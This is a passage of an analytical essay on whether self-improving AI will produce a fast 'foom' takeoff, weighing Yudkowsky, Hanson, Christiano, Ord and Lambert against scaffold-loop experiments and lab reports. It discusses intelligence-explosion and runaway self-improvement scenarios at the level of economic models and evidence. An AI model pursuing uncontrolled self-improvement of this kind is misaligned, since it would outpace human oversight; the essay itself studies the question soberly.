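*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes a 2008 prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that AI would probably go through a "fast, local increase in capability". He called this "AI go FOOM". His argument in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) starts from compound interest. If an investor earns a constant return on a bond and never reinvests it, the earnings grow in a straight line, $y=mt$. If the investor buys more bonds with the returns, then

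$$\frac{dy}{dt}=my$$

and the total grows exponentially. An AI that rewrites its own thinking processes is reinvesting in this sense, because its improvements go into the thing that makes improvements.

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving process either to stall, because improvements would soon stop leading to further improvements, or to accelerate rapidly. He thought steady progress at a pace people could follow was very unlikely, because the returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate.

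One reader asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a slow takeoff when he had also said nobody could predict the course of a takeoff mathematically. Yudkowsky replied that these are different problems. Astronomers may be unable to predict exactly where an asteroid will go, yet still be able to work out how small a region of space it must pass through to hit Earth. He thought the human timescale was a similarly small target. Another reader pointed out that the equation contains no such target, since the constant $m$ can have any value and a small one gives slow growth. That is a fair criticism of the equation, but Yudkowsky's main point was that the rate would change once the improving system was doing the research itself.

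Scaffold loops can hardly refute this prediction. A loop that gains quickly and then levels off fits one of the two outcomes he expected. A loop that kept improving itself at a steady, human pace for years would count against the prediction, but the runs covered here lasted days or weeks.

He also expected the real explosion only when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers. He gave rewriting a standard AI textbook as an example of the ability required, and said that an AI rewriting its own source code would not be enough. A loop that adds a better file-search tool falls far short of that. He allowed that a cascade of smaller improvements might bring an AI to that level, so his theory permits useful scaffold loops beforehand but doesn't require them. The disappointing results so far therefore don't refute the theory, but its supporters also can't cite the successful loops as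 confirmation.

### A reactor that levels off until it doesn't

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the question as one about returns on investment. If an AI spends its mental work on improving itself, how much additional mental work does it get back? He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on a number $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. He described three possibilities for AI:

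| Return $k$ | Yudkowsky's name for it | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | The easy improvements run out, and each further one takes far more work |
| Slightly above 1 | Intelligence combustion | The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and AI would join that process |
| Far above 1 | Intelligence explosion | People could never reinvest their discoveries in faster or larger brains, but an AI could |

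In the fizzle scenario, $w$ units of work bring an improvement of only $\log w$. An AI that invests 1,000 units gets back about 6.91. If it reinvests those too, the return on the total of 1,006.91 units is still about 6.91, so reinvestment adds almost nothing.

Here $k$ has much the same role as the ratio between successive gains in a scaffold loop. The reactor shows why a curve that levels off is poor evidence about what comes next. Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time, and after each pull the neutron level rose and then leveled off. Then they pulled the rod out another twelve inches, $k$ reached 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. Someone watching only the instruments might have expected that last pull to end the same way as the others.

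Fermi could predict what the reactor would do because he understood how neutrons behave. Nobody has a comparable theory of how hard it is to improve an AI. Yudkowsky says he offers the reactor as an illustration, not an argument by analogy, and the same caution applies here. Still, most scaffold experiments keep the model fixed, which is like watching the reactor with the rod in one position. They give some idea of the return with today's models, but they can't show whether the next model would raise it above 1.

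### Many small innovations

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the arguments the two exchanged online, mostly in late 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist, began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements secret, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson didn't deny that tools can improve each other, but he argued that episodes of unusually fast mutual improvement, which he called "storms", usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three storms in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

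Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968, the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet its tools did not seem to make it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his view of the AI revolution as gradual, with each invention opening the way to the next, as gears led to the steam engine and then to the railroad.

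Engelbart's project closely resembled a scaffold loop, because the team kept rebuilding its members' tools while their brains stayed the same. On Hanson's view, a loop working alone should find some quick gains and then run short of ideas. SICA, the early self-editing agent, did roughly that when it kept producing variations on its first idea. AIDE² is harder for him to explain, because it beat an agent that engineers had tuned by hand. But its underlying model had learned from an enormous amount of human writing and code, so it wasn't really cut off from the community of tool builders. Hanson's argument also leaves open whether millions of AI agents could themselves become the community that supplies the small insights.

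Yudkowsky answered that the important difference was recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world but Engelbart's team had not. Both men could therefore accept that tools around a fixed mind have limited effects. They disagreed about what would happen when the mind itself could change, and a scaffold loop doesn't test that.

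### Mediocre self-improvers first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a different case for gradual progress in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving itself, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. The mediocre one will already be useful, so companies will use it and progress will speed up before the great one arrives. He defined a "slow" takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles over a single year. That is still very fast compared with an economy growing at 3% a year, which takes about 23 years to double.

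The systems built so far look a lot like mediocre self-improvers. STOP, Hyperagents and AIDE² all produced improvers that beat the originals in some respect. This supports Christiano on one point, since no loop jumped from being useless at self-improvement to being extremely good at it.

It doesn't settle Christiano's dispute with Yudkowsky, though, because Yudkowsky also allowed for a slow beginning. They disagree about how much the mediocre systems will accomplish before the great ones appear. Christiano expects them to transform research and the economy first, while Yudkowsky expects only modest gains until some threshold, followed by a sudden transformation. An experiment that ends with a better coding agent can't show which will happen.

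### The gradualist reading and its weak points

These results can be read as evidence of gradual progress for three reasons. Most of the gains are real, so self-improvement can work in practice. The gains tend to level off, even in loops that can rewrite their own improvers. And people still decide what counts as better, even in the search that replaced its own evaluators.

For the *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) interviewed Zitong Yang, who had just finished a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford. Yang says that a truly self-directed system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, and would divide that goal into tasks by itself. Today, people still choose which part of the code the AI should improve. Yang also thinks AI isn't good enough at judging its own results. If it can't tell whether its latest change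 was good, the loop may stop after the first round.

Supporters of fast takeoff can reasonably answer that the loops that leveled off had fixed weights, which rules out the strongest form of self-improvement. Yudkowsky's argument was about an AI that changes how it thinks, whereas a scaffold loop leaves the model unchanged. Such a loop could stall at the model's ceiling while AI progress as a whole kept speeding up. By the same reasoning, though, rapid gains in a scaffold loop aren't much evidence for fast takeoff either.

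The threshold reply is weaker because it is so flexible. Yudkowsky supported it by noting that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees despite broadly similar brain anatomy, though he called this only a light suggestion. Some results hint at thresholds on a small scale. For example, STOP improved its improver with GPT-4 but damaged it with GPT-3.5. But these thresholds separate loops that work from loops that don't, and nobody has observed one beyond which the gains begin to grow.

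A third reply is that a jump can matter even if it happens only once. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already identified. It then gets 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if it uses the extra power so badly that it works only ten times faster, the fifty years become five. Getting the computers was not recursive, but every later improvement now runs on far more hardware and so has a larger effect. In his terms, a one-time gain could push a slow process past the critical point.

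A new scaffold can provide a windfall of this kind. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent roughly tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on software problems, and anyone with a copy of the code could have had the same gain immediately. But most of the large gains came from improving bare scaffolds, which the companies that build the best models don't usually use. Those companies would probably gain something closer to the few points that automated searches have added to good hand-built agents.

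### How far the evidence should move anyone

A small calculation shows how much these results should change a person's mind. Suppose someone considers the fast view and the gradual view equally likely. Suppose also that the chance of seeing a scaffold loop compound by now would have been 20% if the fast view were right and 5% if the gradual view were right. These numbers are invented, and other people would choose different ones.

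Nobody has yet shown a loop whose gains compound. The fast view gave that outcome a probability of 80% and the gradual view gave it 95%. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{fast}\mid\text{none seen})=\frac{0.5\times 0.80}{0.5\times 0.80+0.5\times 0.95}\approx 0.46$$

The even odds become 46 to 54. That is a small shift, because both views expected to see no compounding yet.

The answer depends mainly on how strongly the fast view predicted early success. Here the gradual view keeps its 5% and the starting odds stay even:

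| Version of the fast view | Chance it gave to compounding by now | Probability of the fast view after none appears |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold loops should already be compounding | 60% | 30% |
| Some might be | 20% | 46% |
| None will until an AI can do AI theory | 1% | 51% |

Anyone who expected today's loops to take off should now be a good deal less confident. Someone who holds Yudkowsky's threshold view has almost no reason to change it, and in this example the result very slightly supports it.

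Very few studies compare early and late improvers fairly, so compounding might have occurred without anyone noticing. If the tests would have caught it only half the time, the probability of the fast view in the second row rises from 46% to 48%. One well-established case of compounding would have been much more informative than the absence of one, raising that probability from 50% to 80% under the second row's assumptions.

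### From better scaffolds to better models

Scaffold loops could still contribute indirectly to a takeoff through a slower cycle, in which good scaffolds help people train better models and those models design the next scaffolds.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a real example of the first part. It uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to propose changes to programs, and automated tests to decide which changes to keep. The Gemini models in AlphaEvolve helped speed up the training of their successors. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster on average, and that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

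A large gain on one task can become a small gain overall. AlphaEvolve sped up one piece of code by 23% but shortened training by only 1%, which implies that the code took up only about 5% of the training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it run instantly, training would have been only about 5% shorter. Larger savings would have to come from other parts of the process.

If AlphaEvolve found fifty separate 1% savings in a year, training time would fall to $0.99^{50}$, or about 60% of its original length, and the same computers could do about 1.65 times as much training. That would be worth a great deal of money to Google, but it is a modest gain by comparison with existing growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective training compute already grows more than tenfold a year.

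The larger loop is also much slower. AlphaEvolve can test a change to a program in minutes or hours, but it benefits from cheaper training only when a new Gemini model is ready. Its developers described the gains as moderate and said this feedback takes months. A scaffold loop can run hundreds of rounds in that time, but they all use the same model.

AlphaEvolve found a faster program without changing its own scaffold, just as a fixed designer found better agents in Meta-Harness. If AlphaEvolve's developers used a scaffold loop to improve it, the gains from a better scaffold could add to those from faster programs. We would know that the gains compounded only if each new model found larger savings than the last for the same effort.

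### The condition for a software explosion

Economists have a standard way to ask whether such feedback could run away on existing hardware. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lays out the mathematics. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much AI labor a given amount of computing power provides. Research raises $A$ at the rate

$$\dot A=\delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

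where $\dot A$ is the speed of improvement, $L$ is the amount of research labor and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If twice as many researchers produce less than twice the progress, $\lambda$ is below 1. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

If AI does all the research, the labor depends on the efficiency. With computing power $C$, it is $L=CA$, and the equation becomes

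$$\dot A=\delta C^{\lambda}A^{r},\qquad r=1+\lambda-\beta$$

Ord calls the exponent $r$, but it is different from the earlier $r$, which was the ratio between successive gains. If $C$ stays fixed, progress runs away when $r$ is greater than 1, which means that $\lambda$ must be greater than $\beta$. The extra research labor from more efficient AI has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

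If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4, then $r$ is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within four years. If the two values are swapped, $r$ is 0.8, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so growth continues but keeps slowing in percentage terms. In the first case, the equation would stop being accurate before $A$ became infinite, but progress could be extremely fast until then.

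Ord argues that this condition makes the most extreme kind of explosion look easier than it is. In the equation, every improvement feeds back at once, whereas real AI systems improve in steps. Someone has to make a change, test it and put it to use before the next round can benefit. He calls the time each round takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity at a particular date.

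For that, two things must both be true. If round $n$ takes time $T_n$ and adds $\Delta A_n$, then

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}T_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\Delta A_n=\infty$$

For improvement to become infinite in a finite time, the rounds have to get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time, and the gains must add up without limit. Ord gives an example from a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The researchers now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on, and the speed reaches infinity after four years. Each round only doubles the speed, so the whole effect comes from the rounds getting shorter.

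Scaffold loops have some of the shortest generation times of any kind of AI improvement. Ord estimates that designing a better scaffold takes seconds, designing a better method for a model's main training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. In the experiments, however, each step took hours because of testing, with an average of about two hours in AIDE², three in Agentic Harness Engineering and four in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A better agent doesn't necessarily shorten the steps, because it still has to work through the test tasks, and harder tasks take longer.

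Short rounds also help little without something new to improve. Ord thinks that a fixed agent repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold might make some gains but is very unlikely to take off, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. His view is consistent with the results, though he bases it on general reasoning rather than these experiments.

### What the experiments measure

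The scaffold experiments mostly report how many more tasks an agent solves after a certain number of rounds, for one kind of work and one set of weights. They do not measure $r$. Ord's $A$ is the amount of AI labor that a unit of computing power provides, so an agent that fixes 10% more bugs by using twice as many tokens has a better score but a lower $A$.

A few results come closer. When AIDE47 served as the outer agent, it reached about the same performance as the original in half as many steps. If the steps take the same resources, AIDE47 was roughly twice as efficient at one research task. To estimate $r$, we would also need to know how long the next doubling takes when AIDE47 does the work, and how long the one after that takes. Estimating $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately would take further experiments, one varying the number of agents working in parallel and another tracking how much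 effort each improvement of the same size needs as the easy ones run out.

Even good measurements would not settle whether growth will run away, because, as Ord points out, that depends on the whole course of the process, including parts nobody has reached yet. Returns above 1 over some range are evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 are evidence against it, but later returns could reverse either conclusion. He gives the example of an AI whose ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. A simple model would suggest a curve heading for infinity, but a curve that never reaches infinity fits the same data just as well.

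Progress can also look explosive because of the scale used to measure it. If we measure an agent by the average time it works between mistakes, that number goes to infinity as the agent approaches perfect reliability, while its share of correct answers only rises to 100%. Ord notes that such an agent might still be unable to learn new skills or have original ideas. So even if a scaffold loop someday made a coding agent perfect on its benchmark, this might only mean that the benchmark was no longer a useful test, not that an explosion had begun.

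### What the laboratories report

AI companies' own evidence about self-improvement concerns a much larger loop. A laboratory changes weights, data, training methods and scaffolds, buys more computers and employs thousands of people. Its research may speed up through its other work even if scaffold loops stall, so a speedup doesn't show that scaffold loops compound.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Schlak adds that AI writes more than 80% of the code, though developers still have to check it line by line because it too often doesn't work. He quotes Anthropic as saying that recursive self-improvement had not been achieved, but could come "before most institutions are prepared".

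Eight times as much code is not eight times as much progress. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup when only part of the work gets faster:

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the work that speeds up and $s$ is how many times faster it becomes. If writing code took 40% of a research project's time and became eight times faster, the whole project would be only about 1.5 times faster. If writing code took no time at all, the speedup would still be below 1.7. The 40% is only an illustration, and the laboratories may also be automating the other 60%. The amount of code is also a poor measure, because a longer program can be worse than a short one.

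Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, builds a broader argument on the same law in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He says recursive self-improvement requires that the loop be closed so that models can keep producing better models, that each model bring a larger improvement than the last, and that the process continue without losing efficiency. He expects models to become central to AI development but thinks friction will break these assumptions and make progress look more linear than exponential.

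Lambert gives three sources of friction. First, automated research works best when it has a single number to improve, such as a model's prediction error, but building a leading model means balancing many goals. He says over 90% of the challenge in a model's later training is gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without damaging its other abilities. Second, each added agent helps less, because similar models have similar ideas and people can't direct them all. A researcher can manage three or four agents, and some can use thirty or forty, but few could think up three hundred tasks a day. The third, which he considers fairly minor, is that people in a company will keep arguing over who gets its computers, and no company is likely to hand billions of dollars' worth of them to an AI working alone.

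The scaffold experiments best support Lambert's first point. Loops that raised the score on legal tasks gained little or nothing on other professional work, as he would expect from a search that optimizes a single score. The experiments hardly test his second point, that $\lambda$ is well below 1. That claim also depends partly on people continuing to assign the work. If a model could choose good research questions, the limit on how many tasks a person can invent would no longer apply. Lambert expects models to run into the same problem, but he bases this on experience with AI research, not on a measurement.

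In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Anthropic had earlier said that nobody had achieved it. Both statements can be true, because people use the phrase for very different situations. Ord uses it even where people still do almost all the work and the gains soon taper off, and by that definition it has clearly begun. Lambert's stricter definition requires each generation of models to improve the next by more than the previous generation did, which the figures for code don't show.

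Progress along Lambert's straight line could still be fast and unsafe. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade's progress would arrive every year. Companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to find and fix problems. The absence of compounding is therefore a reason to doubt one kind of fast takeoff, but it doesn't rule out very rapid change.

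Experts who work on self-improving systems disagree about what comes next. Jeff Clune, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on automated agent design, told Schlak that he sees about a 10% chance of a self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. He co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that has raised more than \$650 million to build one, so he has a financial stake in the answer. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the Gödel machine, also expects AI to overcome its present limits, but he thinks the real leap will come when robots can operate machines and build more robots. That loop would be far slower than rewriting a scaffold, because every generation of robots would need factories and materials.
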